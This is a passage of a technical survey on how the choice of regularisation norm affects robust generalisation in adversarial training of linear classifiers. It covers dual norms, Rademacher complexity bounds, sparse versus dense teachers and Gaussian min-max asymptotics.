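# How the choice of regularisation norm affects generalisation in adversarial training

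## Adversarial training of a linear classifier

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model so that small, deliberate changes to its inputs do not change its answers. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on a set of examples, where the loss is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. Adversarial training replaces each example with the most damaging version an attacker could make within a fixed limit, called the perturbation budget, and minimises the average loss on those versions. The resulting model can still do well on its training examples and badly on new ones. How badly depends partly on regularisation, which is any influence on the fit that favours small weights. The size of the weights is measured by a norm, which is a measure of a vector's length, and weights that are small in one norm can be large in another. Since about 2019, theorists have been working out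 which norm suits which attack, mostly for linear models.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a neural network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it misclassify them. They found a change that was hard to see for every network and image they tried, and named the altered images adversarial examples. Random noise reduces accuracy far less. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was 51%. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced it to zero.

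In their tests of plain linear classifiers with a very weak penalty on the squared weights, an average distortion of 0.062 per pixel was enough to make a classifier wrong on every training image. With a very strong penalty, the attacker needed 0.14, but the error on ordinary test images rose from 7.4% to 20%.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why linear models are so fragile. A linear model adds up one contribution per input feature. If there are n features, the average weight has magnitude m, and the attacker shifts every feature by ε in the unfavourable direction, the total changes by εmn. This change grows with the number of features, even though no single feature moves by more than ε. The explanation is exact for linear models. In the paper, a linear model for telling 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and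 99% on images with every pixel shifted by 0.25. Goodfellow et al. thought the same mechanism explained the fragility of deep networks, but this is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many different linear pieces of the network, which contradicts the assumption that the network is close to linear around the image.

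Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the defence in the form that most later work uses:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), the maximum running over all allowed perturbations δ.

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x an input, y its correct label and L the loss. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it by taking repeated small steps that raise the loss and returning to the allowed set after each one. Their best networks of 2017 kept over 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, against the strongest attacks the team tried. Networks trained this way tend to do much worse on attacked test images than on attacked training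 images. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) connects this gap to the choice of norm.

### Dual norms and the worst perturbation

A linear classifier has one weight per feature. For an input x with d features, it computes the score ⟨w, x⟩ = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d and predicts the sign of that score. The label y is +1 or −1, and the product y⟨w, x⟩, called the margin, is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong.

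The definition of an adversarial example has hardly changed over the years. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) it is still an input x̃ on which the model goes wrong although the distance ‖x − x̃‖ from a real input is very small. What counts as small depends on the norm behind those double bars. The usual family is the ℓp norms,

‖x‖_p = (|x₁|^p + … + |x_d|^p)^(1/p), for p of at least 1.

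For p = 1 the ℓp norm is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, for p = 2 it is the Euclidean length, and as p goes to infinity it becomes the largest absolute value, the ℓ∞ norm. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, an attacker may change every pixel of an image by up to ε. An ℓ2 budget limits the sum of the squared changes, so a large change to one pixel leaves less for the others.

Each norm on inputs has a partner on weights, its dual norm:

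‖w‖* = the largest value of ⟨w, δ⟩ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1.

The dual norm of the weight vector is the most that a perturbation of unit size can add to the score. The dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓp* norm, where 1/p + 1/p* = 1. So ℓ1 is dual to ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is dual to itself.

The inner maximisation now has an exact solution. Take a loss g that falls, or at least never rises, as the margin grows. The margin after a perturbation is

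y⟨w, x + δ⟩ = y⟨w, x⟩ + y⟨w, δ⟩.

The attacker controls only the last term and wants it as low as possible. If δ is within the budget then so is −δ, so the sign of y makes no difference, and by the definition of the dual norm the lowest reachable value is −ε‖w‖*. Therefore

max g(y⟨w, x + δ⟩) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε equals g(y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖*).

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version for convex losses and arbitrary norms. The result also covers regression, where the attack increases the absolute error of the prediction by the same ε‖w‖*. The reduction in the formula is the same for every training point. The formula also turns the min-max problem into an ordinary minimisation, which is convex if g is convex. This is the main reason the theory has got so far with linear models.

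Suppose w = (3, 1) and the point x = (0.5, −0.5) has label +1, so its margin is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. With a budget of 0.3, an ℓ∞ attacker lowers both coordinates by 0.3. The ℓ1 norm of w is 4, so the margin drops by 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, to −0.2, and the prediction flips. An ℓ2 attacker with the same budget does best by moving x directly against w, a change of roughly (−0.285, −0.095). The ℓ2 norm of w is √10, about 3.16, so the margin drops by about 0.95, to 0.05, and the point is still classified correctly.

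### Clean, boundary and robust error

Three error rates describe how a classifier does on new data. Clean error is the probability that it misclassifies an unperturbed test input. Boundary error is the probability that it classifies the input correctly but an attacker can flip the answer within the budget. Robust error is the probability that some perturbation within the budget, possibly none at all, gives a wrong answer. Since doing nothing is always within the budget, every clean mistake is also a robust mistake. The remaining robust mistakes are inputs that the classifier gets right until someone perturbs them, and those are exactly the boundary cases. No input can belong to both groups, so

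robust error = clean error + boundary error.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced this decomposition, with a toy example in which lowering one of its two parts greatly raises the other. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between consecutive stripes of width ε. A classifier that reproduces the stripes has a clean error of zero, but its robust error is 100% because every input is within ε of a stripe with the other label. A classifier that always answers +1 has a clean error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because no attack can change its answer.

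For a linear classifier, the boundary cases are the inputs whose margin lies between 0 and ε‖w‖*. Doubling w doubles every margin and the width of this band, so the error rates don't change. Test errors therefore depend only on the direction of w, and the regularisation norm affects them by favouring some directions during training.

### Where regularisation comes from

The most familiar source is an explicit penalty, a term that the designer adds to the training loss. With it, the training problem for a linear classifier is to minimise

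g(y₁⟨w, x₁⟩ − ε‖w‖*) + … + g(yₙ⟨w, xₙ⟩ − ε‖w‖*) + λR(w),

where n is the number of training points, R(w) is some function of the weights such as ‖w‖₁ or ‖w‖₂², and λ sets its strength. The designer is free to choose R. The attack fixes the norm inside the loss, but nothing forces the penalty to use the same one.

Regularisation can also be implicit, coming from the training algorithm or the architecture without an explicit penalty. For example, when many weight vectors fit the data equally well, plain gradient descent tends to find one with a small ℓ2 norm.

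The perturbation term ε‖w‖* looks like a penalty, and under one particular threat it is one. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, studied the hinge loss, which is 1 minus the margin when the margin is below 1 and zero otherwise. They gave the attacker a single budget c to divide among all the training points, and assumed that no linear classifier gets every point right. Some point is then always on the wrong side, where each unit of lost margin adds a full unit of loss. The attacker can do no better than to use the whole budget on that point, so the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss plus the explicit penalty c‖w‖*.

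Adversarial training gives each point its own perturbation budget, which breaks the equivalence. A point with a margin above 1 + ε‖w‖* has zero hinge loss, whether or not it is attacked. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed the same fading in their logistic model, where the perturbation term begins to disappear once predictions are confident enough. An ℓ1 penalty added to the training loss never disappears this way. They also saw a large practical difference on MNIST, where adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well, but an ℓ1 penalty with a coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer was too strong and kept the training error above 5%. That experiment used multi-layer networks, in which an ℓ1 penalty overstates an attacker's effect even more, so the size of the gap does not carry over to linear models, though the fading does. If several weight vectors classify all the training points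 with large enough margins, the perturbation term no longer distinguishes between them under the hinge loss, so the choice between them depends on the explicit penalty or the optimiser.

### The shape of a norm

"Geometry" in this literature refers to the shape of a norm's unit ball, the set of vectors with length at most 1. In two dimensions, the ℓ2 ball is a disc. The ℓ1 ball is a diamond with its corners on the axes, at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The ℓ∞ ball is a square with corners at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), where both coordinates have their largest possible magnitude.

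Suppose training has to give the point x = (2, 1) a score of 1. The weights that do so form the straight line 2w₁ + w₂ = 1. To find the weights with the smallest ℓ1 norm, we can grow a diamond from the origin until it touches the line. It touches at a corner, (0.5, 0), and every corner of the diamond has a zero coordinate. This is why minimising the ℓ1 norm favours sparse weights, which are mostly zero. A growing disc, which represents the ℓ2 norm, touches the same line at (0.4, 0.2), and a growing square, which represents the ℓ∞ norm, touches it at (1/3, 1/3).

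| Norm kept smallest | Weights | ℓ1 norm | ℓ2 norm | ℓ∞ norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | (0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ℓ2 | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| ℓ∞ | (1/3, 1/3) | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

All three weight vectors give the point the same score. An ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε lowers that score by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights, so flipping the prediction takes a budget of 2 for the sparse weights and 1.5 for the even ones. An ℓ2 attacker needs the largest budget to flip the prediction for the weights in the middle row.

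In two dimensions these differences are modest, but in d dimensions the ℓ1 norm of a vector can be anywhere from 1 to √d times its ℓ2 norm. The ratio is smallest for vectors with a single nonzero entry and largest for vectors whose entries all have the same magnitude. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the effect of an ℓ∞ attack on the scores of two classifiers with equal ℓ2 norms can differ by a factor of √784 = 28. Tsilivis and colleagues conclude that a separator that maximises its ℓ2 distance from the training points may do badly on test points that move within ℓ∞ balls, while one that maximises the ℓ∞ distance may do better.

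### The teacher model and the proportional limit

The classifier must resist attacks on the training points, but it must also classify new inputs correctly. If the true label depends equally on all the features, a classifier with sparse weights will often misclassify new inputs even without an attack. Weighing robustness on the training points against accuracy on new inputs requires a model of how the data are generated.

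The standard way to generate the data is with a teacher model. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2026) uses an unknown teacher vector w⋆ with d entries, drawn independently from a distribution with finite variance. Each input x consists of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, and its label is the sign of the teacher's score ⟨w⋆, x⟩/√d. Dividing by √d keeps the score at a moderate size however many features there are. To make the labels noisy, Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ is added to the score before taking its sign, which gives the probit model. The learner is given n labelled inputs, but not w⋆, and fits its own vector w by adversarial training with a penalty.

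Clean error then depends on the angle between the learned weights and the teacher. Boundary error depends on both that angle and ε‖w‖*/‖w‖₂, because the spread of scores for Gaussian inputs is proportional to ‖w‖₂ and the vulnerable band has width ε‖w‖*. Real images are not independent Gaussian numbers. Vilucchio and colleagues call the assumption restrictive and point to related problems where predictions made for Gaussian data also hold for other data, though they do not prove this for their own setting.

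Exact results come from the proportional limit, in which n and d both go to infinity while the sample ratio α = n/d stays fixed. For example, a hundred examples with a thousand features give α = 0.1. In the classical limit, where d is fixed and n grows, the sum of losses outgrows a penalty of fixed strength, so the choice of norm matters less and less. In the proportional limit, data stay scarce relative to the number of unknowns, so the penalty keeps its influence. Random fluctuations still average out, and the error rates converge to values that can be computed.

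An ℓ∞ budget ε has to scale with the dimension d. Weights of moderate size have an ℓ1 norm proportional to d, so after the division by √d, an ℓ∞ attack shifts the score by roughly ε√d. Goodfellow and colleagues described this growth. To keep the attack and the score comparable, ε shrinks like 1/√d in the theory, while an ℓ2 budget can stay constant.

The dual norm is a natural choice for the penalty because the closed form multiplies ‖w‖* by ε, so keeping it small limits the damage from an attack. The penalty also affects how close the learned weights come to the teacher, and a different norm may be better for learning the right direction from few examples. The closed form therefore doesn't settle which norm of the weights training should keep small for a given perturbation norm and budget.

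## Generalisation bounds point to the dual norm (2019–2020)

The first answers came from generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a classifier can do on new data than on its training data. These bounds hold for any data distribution, so they don't require a teacher model or Gaussian inputs. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) wanted to explain why deep networks are more accurate on attacked training images than on attacked test images. On CIFAR10, the two accuracies can be about 96% and 47%. Their paper, *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, appeared at ICML in 2019 and deals mainly with linear classifiers under ℓ∞ attacks. In *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020) extended the analysis to every ℓp attack and tightened the constants.

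VC dimension, an older measure of complexity that usually grows with the number of parameters, does not help in choosing a norm. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal had shown in 2018 that the VC dimension of linear classifiers does not increase under attack. Yin and colleagues used Rademacher complexity instead, which depends on the norms of the weights and inputs and so changes with the choice of norm.

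### Rademacher complexity and the margin bound

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of predictors can fit random labels. Take the class H of all linear classifiers whose weights have norm at most W, in some norm still to be chosen. W is the radius of the class. Replace the true labels of the n training inputs with coin flips σ₁, …, σₙ, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Find the member of the class whose scores agree best with the coin flips, and average the agreement over all possible flips:

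Rad(H) = average over σ of the maximum over w in H of (1/n)(σ₁⟨w, x₁⟩ + … + σₙ⟨w, xₙ⟩).

Coin flips have no pattern to learn. If some classifier in H nearly always matches them, then H can fit chance patterns in the training sample, so low training error is weak evidence of low test error.

When H is a norm ball of radius W, the maximum equals W/n times the dual norm of σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ, by the definition of the dual norm. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, so if the weights are constrained in the ℓ2 norm, Rad(H) is at most W max‖xᵢ‖₂/√n. The dual of the ℓ1 norm is the ℓ∞ norm, so if the weights are constrained in the ℓ1 norm, Rad(H) is at most W max‖xᵢ‖∞ √(2 log(2d)/n).

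Under attack, the quantity that matters for each training point is its worst-case margin, y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖*. Putting this in place of the score gives the adversarial Rademacher complexity:

Rad_ε(H) = average over σ of the maximum over w in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ(yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − ε‖w‖*).

The link to test error goes through the ramp loss. Choose a threshold γ. The ramp loss of a point is 1 if its worst-case margin is zero or negative, 0 if the margin is at least γ, and falls in a straight line in between. Then, with probability at least 1 − η over the draw of the training set, every w in H satisfies

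robust error ≤ average ramp loss on the training set + (2/γ) Rad_ε(H) + 3√(log(2/η)/(2n)).

The last term doesn't depend on the norm, and is about 0.04 with 10,000 training points and η = 0.05. Doubling the weights doubles every margin, so doubling W and γ together doesn't change the bound, and only the ratio W/γ matters. A good bound requires two things that both depend on the choice of norm: a classifier that gives most training points a large margin relative to W, and a class with low adversarial complexity.

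### What an attack adds

The adversarial complexity is at most the standard complexity plus a term proportional to ε. The proof is short and shows where the dual norm arises.

Let v be the average coin flip, (σ₁ + … + σₙ)/n. The expression inside the maximum is then the sum of a score part, (1/n) Σ σᵢyᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩, and an attack part, −εv‖w‖*. The maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima, so we can bound the two parts separately.

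In the score part, multiplying a fair coin flip σᵢ by a fixed label yᵢ gives another fair coin flip, so the labels make no difference and the average of the maximum is Rad(H).

For the attack part, let D be the largest dual norm ‖w‖* of any weight vector in the class. If v is negative, the maximum is ε|v|D. If v is positive, the maximum is zero, reached at w = 0. Since v and −v are equally likely, the average over the coin flips is εD/2 times the average of |v|.

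It remains to bound |v|. Its average is at most the square root of the average of v². When we expand v², the products σᵢσⱼ of different coin flips average to zero and the n squares each contribute 1/n², which leaves 1/n. So the average of |v| is at most 1/√n, and

Rad_ε(H) ≤ Rad(H) + εD/(2√n).

Yin and colleagues had proved this for ℓ∞ attacks without the factor of 1/2, which Awasthi and colleagues added.

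Both papers also prove lower bounds. Flipping all the coins and replacing w by −w changes the sign of the attack part but not the score part, so Rad_ε(H) has a second expression with +εv‖w‖* in place of −εv‖w‖*. Averaging the two expressions cancels the attack parts and shows that Rad_ε(H) is at least Rad(H). A similar argument cancels the score parts and shows that Rad_ε(H) is at least εD/(2√(2n)). The upper bound is therefore at most 1 + √2, or about 2.4, times the larger of these two lower bounds. Because the second lower bound grows with D, no proof could remove the dependence on D from the adversarial complexity.

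Awasthi and colleagues suggested that the same advice might hold for attacks measured in an arbitrary norm, and left this for future work. Vilucchio and colleagues later gave a bound that covers such attacks, for a broad family of penalties. They take a penalty R(w) that is strongly convex with parameter μ, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere at least as fast as μ/2 times a squared norm. Call that norm N, and let H contain all w with R(w) ≤ W². Then

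Rad_ε(H) ≤ W max N*(xᵢ) √(2/(μn)) + (ε/(2√n)) × the largest ‖w‖* in H,

where N* is the dual of N. The first term depends on the penalty and the inputs but not on the attack. The second depends on the penalty only through the largest dual norm it allows. With the penalty ‖w‖₂², for which μ is 2, the first term becomes the familiar W max‖xᵢ‖₂/√n.

This version does not cover the ℓ1 norm, which is not strongly convex. For r between 1 and 2, the penalty ‖w‖_r² has μ = 2(r − 1), so the first term grows without limit as r approaches 1. At r = 1, the separate ℓ1 bound applies instead, with its factor of √(2 log(2d)). The attack term does not require convexity, so it applies unchanged to the ℓ1 class.

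### The dimension factor

For an ℓp attack and a class of weights with ℓr norm at most W, D is the largest ℓp* norm that a vector of ℓr norm W can have. There are two cases. If r is at most p*, the ℓp* norm of a vector is never larger than its ℓr norm. The two are equal for a vector with a single nonzero entry, so D = W. If r is larger than p*, the worst vector spreads its weight evenly. A vector whose d entries all equal W/d^(1/r) has ℓr norm W and ℓp* norm W d^(1/p* − 1/r), and Hölder's inequality shows that no vector in the class does worse. Together,

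D = W max(d^(1/p* − 1/r), 1).

The second factor is where the dimension enters. For MNIST, where d = 784, it takes these values:

| Norm constrained | ℓ∞ attack (p* = 1) | ℓ2 attack (p* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | 28 | 1 |
| ℓ3 | 85 | 3 |
| ℓ∞ | 784 | 28 |

Under an ℓ∞ attack, an ℓ2 constraint makes the attack term 28 times as large as an ℓ1 constraint with the same W. The term shrinks as 1/√n, so making up the difference would take 784 times as many training points. This is the original argument for the dual norm. Yin and colleagues concluded that under ℓ∞ attacks the adversarial complexity must grow with a power of the dimension unless the ℓ1 norm of the weights is bounded.

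However, the general result leads Awasthi and colleagues to recommend any r from 1 to p*, not only the dual norm p*, because the factor is 1 throughout that range. For an ℓ2 attack, the range includes both ℓ1 and ℓ2. Within the range, p* gives the largest ball for a given norm bound. Every vector with ℓ1 norm at most W also has ℓ2 norm at most W, so the ℓ2 class contains more classifiers while the attack term stays the same, though its standard complexity may be higher.

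How much a factor of 28 matters depends on the inputs. If all 784 pixels of an image have magnitude 1, its ℓ2 norm is 28, and the standard complexity of the ℓ2 class is as large as 28W/√n. An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.1 adds 1.4W/√n, or 5%. If only one pixel is nonzero, the standard complexity is W/√n, and the same attack more than doubles the total.

Yin and colleagues tested the effect of dimension separately from that of the standard term. They made a smaller version of MNIST by merging each 2 × 2 block of pixels into one, and a larger version by splitting each pixel of value a into four pixels of value a/2. The three datasets had 196, 784 and 3,136 features, but every image kept its ℓ2 norm. The standard term for an ℓ2 class is therefore the same across the datasets, while the dimension factor doubles at each step, from 14 to 28 to 56. The team trained linear classifiers adversarially on each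 dataset without a penalty. At equal ε, the gap between adversarial training and test error increased with the dimension, as the bound suggests.

In a second experiment, they trained a linear classifier for all ten digits on 1,000 randomly drawn images, with ten runs for each combination of ε and penalty strength. A stronger ℓ1 penalty reduced the gap. This is limited support for the dual norm because they did not compare ℓ1 with an ℓ2 penalty, and a heavy enough penalty of almost any kind will close the gap by making the classifier do badly on the training data too.

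Both papers tried to extend the argument to neural networks, with less success. For networks with one hidden layer, Awasthi and colleagues found an upper bound that contains the same factor max(d^(1/p* − 1/r), 1), multiplied by a second factor that grows with the square root of d times the number of neurons. Choosing r well removes only the first factor. Yin and colleagues proved a lower bound that grows with √d for networks of any depth, if the only constraint is on the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most that each layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector). They also trained a four-layer network on MNIST, and the adversarial gap again shrank as the ℓ1 penalty grew.

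### The radius also depends on the norm

Comparing dimension factors at the same W is not quite fair, because a class can contain a good classifier only if its radius W is at least that classifier's norm, which changes with r. Suppose the best weight vector has 784 equal entries and an ℓ2 norm of 1. An ℓ2 class with W = 1 contains it, and the dimension factor under an ℓ∞ attack is 28. Its ℓ1 norm is 28, so an ℓ1 class needs W = 28, but the dimension factor is 1. The attack terms for the two classes are therefore equal. Tsilivis and colleagues raised this objection in 2024 and concluded that the earlier bounds do not settle the best choice of r.

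Part of the case for the dual norm still holds. Vilucchio and colleagues consider the smallest class that contains a given teacher w⋆, whose radius is therefore the teacher's norm. They make the argument for norms that weigh features unevenly, but it is just as simple for ℓp norms. The class contains w⋆, so its largest dual norm D is at least ‖w⋆‖*. If the class is a ball in the dual norm, D equals ‖w⋆‖*, so no other norm can give a smaller attack term, whatever the teacher. Another norm can tie, as ℓ2 does in the example above.

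The standard complexity has no such guarantee. It is roughly the teacher's norm times the size of the inputs, with the inputs measured in the dual of the norm that constrains the weights. Constraining the weights in the dual of the attack norm has no special advantage for this term, and a different norm can make it much smaller.

Tsilivis and colleagues worked this out for the case where a teacher labels every input correctly and no perturbation within the budget can change its answer. Training can then reach a robust training error of zero, which is the adversarial form of interpolation. They consider classifiers that maximise the robust margin, which is the smallest score over the training points and their allowed perturbations, relative to the ℓr norm of the weights. The ℓr norm of these classifiers may not exceed the teacher's. For ℓ∞ attacks, and leaving out constant factors and a confidence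 term that is the same for both norms, the robust error is at most

for r = 1: (1/√n)(max‖xᵢ‖∞ ‖w⋆‖₁ √(2 log(2d)) + ε‖w⋆‖₁),

for r = 2: (1/√n)(max‖xᵢ‖₂ ‖w⋆‖₂ + ε√d ‖w⋆‖₂).

These bounds are meaningful only if the scale of w⋆ is fixed, for example by requiring the teacher's margin to be at least 1 after the worst perturbation. Otherwise, shrinking w⋆ would shrink the bounds without changing any labels.

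The ratio of the two attack terms is √d‖w⋆‖₂/‖w⋆‖₁, which runs from 1 for a teacher with even weights to √d for the sparsest teacher. The attack term therefore grows faster with dimension under an ℓ2 constraint than under an ℓ1 constraint only if the teacher is sparse.

### Sparse and dense data

Suppose there are 512 features, and every nonzero entry of the teacher and the inputs has magnitude 1. "Dense" means that all 512 entries are nonzero, and "sparse" that four are. A sparse teacher has an ℓ1 norm of 4 and an ℓ2 norm of 2. The ℓ1 attack term is then 4ε, and the ℓ2 attack term is 2 × √512 × ε, or about 45ε. A dense teacher has an ℓ1 norm of 512 and an ℓ2 norm of √512, and both attack terms are 512ε. Adding the standard terms gives the following values for the brackets in the two bounds:

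| Teacher | Inputs | ℓ1 class | ℓ2 class | Smaller bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 1,906 + 512ε | 512 + 512ε | ℓ2, by a logarithmic factor at most |
| Sparse | Dense | 15 + 4ε | 45 + 45ε | ℓ1 |
| Dense | Sparse | 1,906 + 512ε | 45 + 512ε | ℓ2 |
| Sparse | Sparse | 15 + 4ε | 4 + 45ε | ℓ2 for small ε, ℓ1 for large ε |

When both are dense, the two bounds differ only by the factor √(2 log(2d)), which is 3.7 here. Tsilivis and colleagues treat such a factor as minor. They expect ℓ2 to do somewhat better without an attack and the two norms to perform about the same as ε grows.

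When the teacher is sparse and the inputs are dense, ℓ1 regularisation is better even without an attack, as sparse methods usually are on sparse problems. The attack increases this advantage.

In the third row, ℓ2 is better even though the attack is in the ℓ∞ norm. The attack terms are equal, so the advantage comes from the standard terms, which differ by a factor of about 42. The attack term can't grow large enough to make this difference negligible. An input with four nonzero entries has a score of at most 4 under this teacher, while an attacker who can change all 512 features can shift the score by 512ε. The labels are assumed to be robust to the attack, so 512ε must be below 4, which means ε must be below 0.008.

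The fourth row shows the effect of a mismatched norm most clearly. The inputs and the teacher each use only a few features, so the problem is easy without an attack, and the two bounds are similar up to the logarithmic factor. But an ℓ∞ attacker can perturb all 512 features, and the ℓ2 class includes classifiers that put small weights on all of them, so its bound has an attack term that grows with the dimension. The two bounds cross at ε of about 0.26 in the table, but this value means little because it depends on constants that differ between versions of the bound.

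### From bounds to a choice of norm

A smaller upper bound does not prove a smaller error. If the bounds for two methods are 0.3 and 0.4, the actual errors could be 0.25 and 0.1. The lower bounds on the adversarial complexity don't show which method has the smaller error, because they concern the whole class of classifiers. According to Yin and colleagues, the Rademacher complexity of the losses matches, up to constants, the largest difference between training and test error for any classifier in the class. Training selects one classifier, and its difference may be much smaller. The known lower bounds also apply to the complexity of the margins. The complexity of the ramp losses is at most 1/γ times as large, but it can be much smaller.

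These bounds are often too large to guarantee anything. In the dense case above, the standard term for the ℓ2 class is 512/(2√n), even with the favourable constant that Tsilivis and colleagues give. With fewer than 65,536 training points, this term exceeds 1, the highest possible error rate. Vilucchio and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds may not be numerically tight and use them for qualitative guidance.

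The bounds show how the guarantee changes with d, ε and the sparsity of the problem, for every data distribution. They also identify a danger, a class whose dual norm can grow with the dimension, which a designer can remove by choosing another norm. But the norm with the better bound can do worse on a given problem. With a dense teacher and dense inputs, the bounds slightly favour ℓ2, yet in simulations with 512 features, Tsilivis and colleagues found that training methods that favour a small ℓ1 norm had a robust generalisation gap more than 20 percentage points smaller when training data were scarce.

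## The first exact error formulas in high dimensions (2020–2022)

In three papers that first appeared in 2020, theorists calculated the errors of adversarial training exactly instead of bounding them, an approach called exact asymptotics. Their formulas hold only for Gaussian inputs in the proportional limit, but the predicted error rates closely match those in simulations with a few hundred features.

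It works because the test errors of a linear classifier depend on only a few numbers. Take a Gaussian mixture, in which the inputs of the two classes scatter around two opposite centres, μ and −μ. An input with label y is yμ plus d independent standard Gaussian numbers. For a fixed weight vector w, the margin y⟨w, x⟩ is then a Gaussian number with mean ⟨w, μ⟩ and standard deviation ‖w‖₂, and the attacker lowers it by ε‖w‖*. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below t, then

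clean accuracy = Φ(⟨w, μ⟩ / ‖w‖₂),

robust accuracy = Φ((⟨w, μ⟩ − ε‖w‖*) / ‖w‖₂).

*Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, 2020) starts from these two formulas, which contain three summary statistics of the weights: the overlap with the class centre, the ℓ2 norm and the dual norm. These statistics vary from one training set to the next because the learned weights depend on the random training data. In the proportional limit, they converge to constants that solve a small optimisation problem with no random data.

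### Gordon's comparison theorem

The tool for finding that small problem is a theorem that Yehoram Gordon published in 1988. It concerns problems of the form

minimise over w the maximum over u of uᵀGw + ψ(w, u),

where G is an n × d matrix of independent standard Gaussian numbers and ψ is a continuous function that does not involve G. This is the primary problem. The auxiliary problem replaces the matrix with two independent Gaussian vectors, a with n entries and b with d entries:

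minimise over w the maximum over u of ‖w‖₂⟨a, u⟩ + ‖u‖₂⟨b, w⟩ + ψ(w, u).

With 2,000 training points and 1,000 features, this replaces two million random numbers with 3,000. Let C(G) and C(a, b) be the optimal values of the two problems. If w and u range over closed and bounded sets, then for every number c

Pr(C(G) < c) ≤ 2 Pr(C(a, b) ≤ c).

So if the auxiliary value is unlikely to fall below c, the primary value is unlikely to fall below c too.

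The factor of 2 comes from a difference in variance. For fixed w and u, the term uᵀGw has variance ‖u‖₂²‖w‖₂², while the two terms that replace it have twice that variance in total. Gordon's original inequality corrects for this by adding z‖w‖₂‖u‖₂ to the primary problem, where z is another Gaussian variable. With probability 1/2, z is negative and the extra term can then only lower the optimal value, so leaving it out at most doubles the probability.

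The standard application is to bound the smallest singular value of G, which is the least that G stretches any vector of length 1. Here ψ is zero, w and u both have length 1, and the auxiliary value is ‖a‖₂ − ‖b‖₂, or about √n − √d. For a matrix with 10,000 rows and 2,500 columns, that is 100 − 50 = 50. By the inequality, the smallest singular value then has less than a 1% chance of being below 45.

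Gordon's inequality bounds the primary value only from below, which is not enough for an exact formula. Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Hassibi (2014), in *The Gaussian Min-Max Theorem in the Presence of Convexity*, building on work by Mihailo Stojnic, proved the matching inequality

Pr(C(G) > c) ≤ 2 Pr(C(a, b) ≥ c)

under the further conditions that w and u range over convex sets and that ψ is convex in w and concave in u. Convexity allows the minimum and the maximum in the primary problem to trade places without changing its value. After the swap and a change of sign, the maximisation over u becomes a minimisation, and Gordon's inequality applies a second time, now as a bound from above. The same swap can only lower the auxiliary value, so the bound also holds for the auxiliary problem in its original order.

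Together, the two inequalities imply that if the auxiliary value concentrates around some number, the primary value concentrates around the same number. But test errors depend on the minimising w, not on the minimum value. Thrampoulidis and colleagues therefore added a third statement, that the norms of the two minimisers converge to the same limit if the auxiliary objective rises at least quadratically as the norm of w moves away from its optimum.

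### From the training problem to a few scalars

Adversarial training minimises the average of g(yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − ε‖w‖*), with the data inside the loss g. Gordon's theorem requires the Gaussian matrix to appear only in a term uᵀGw. To get the data out of the loss, we can give every training point a new variable vᵢ for its margin, and enforce vᵢ = yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ with a multiplier uᵢ. The problem becomes

minimise over w and v the maximum over u of (1/n) Σ [g(vᵢ − ε‖w‖*) + uᵢ(yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − vᵢ)].

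This step adds a maximisation, after the closed form had removed one, but the data now appear only in products of u and w. The convexity condition also holds, because g is convex and never increases.

In the auxiliary problem, once the length of u is fixed, its best direction is easy to find, so only the length remains as an unknown. The weights w enter through their overlap with the class centre or teacher, their ℓ2 norm, their dual norm and the product ⟨b, w⟩. We can hold the first three fixed and optimise everything else. The variables vᵢ then separate into n one-dimensional problems of the form

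minimise over v: (x − v)²/(2κ) + g(v),

whose optimal value is called the Moreau envelope of g at x. As n grows, the average of these n values converges to an expectation, and the randomness disappears.

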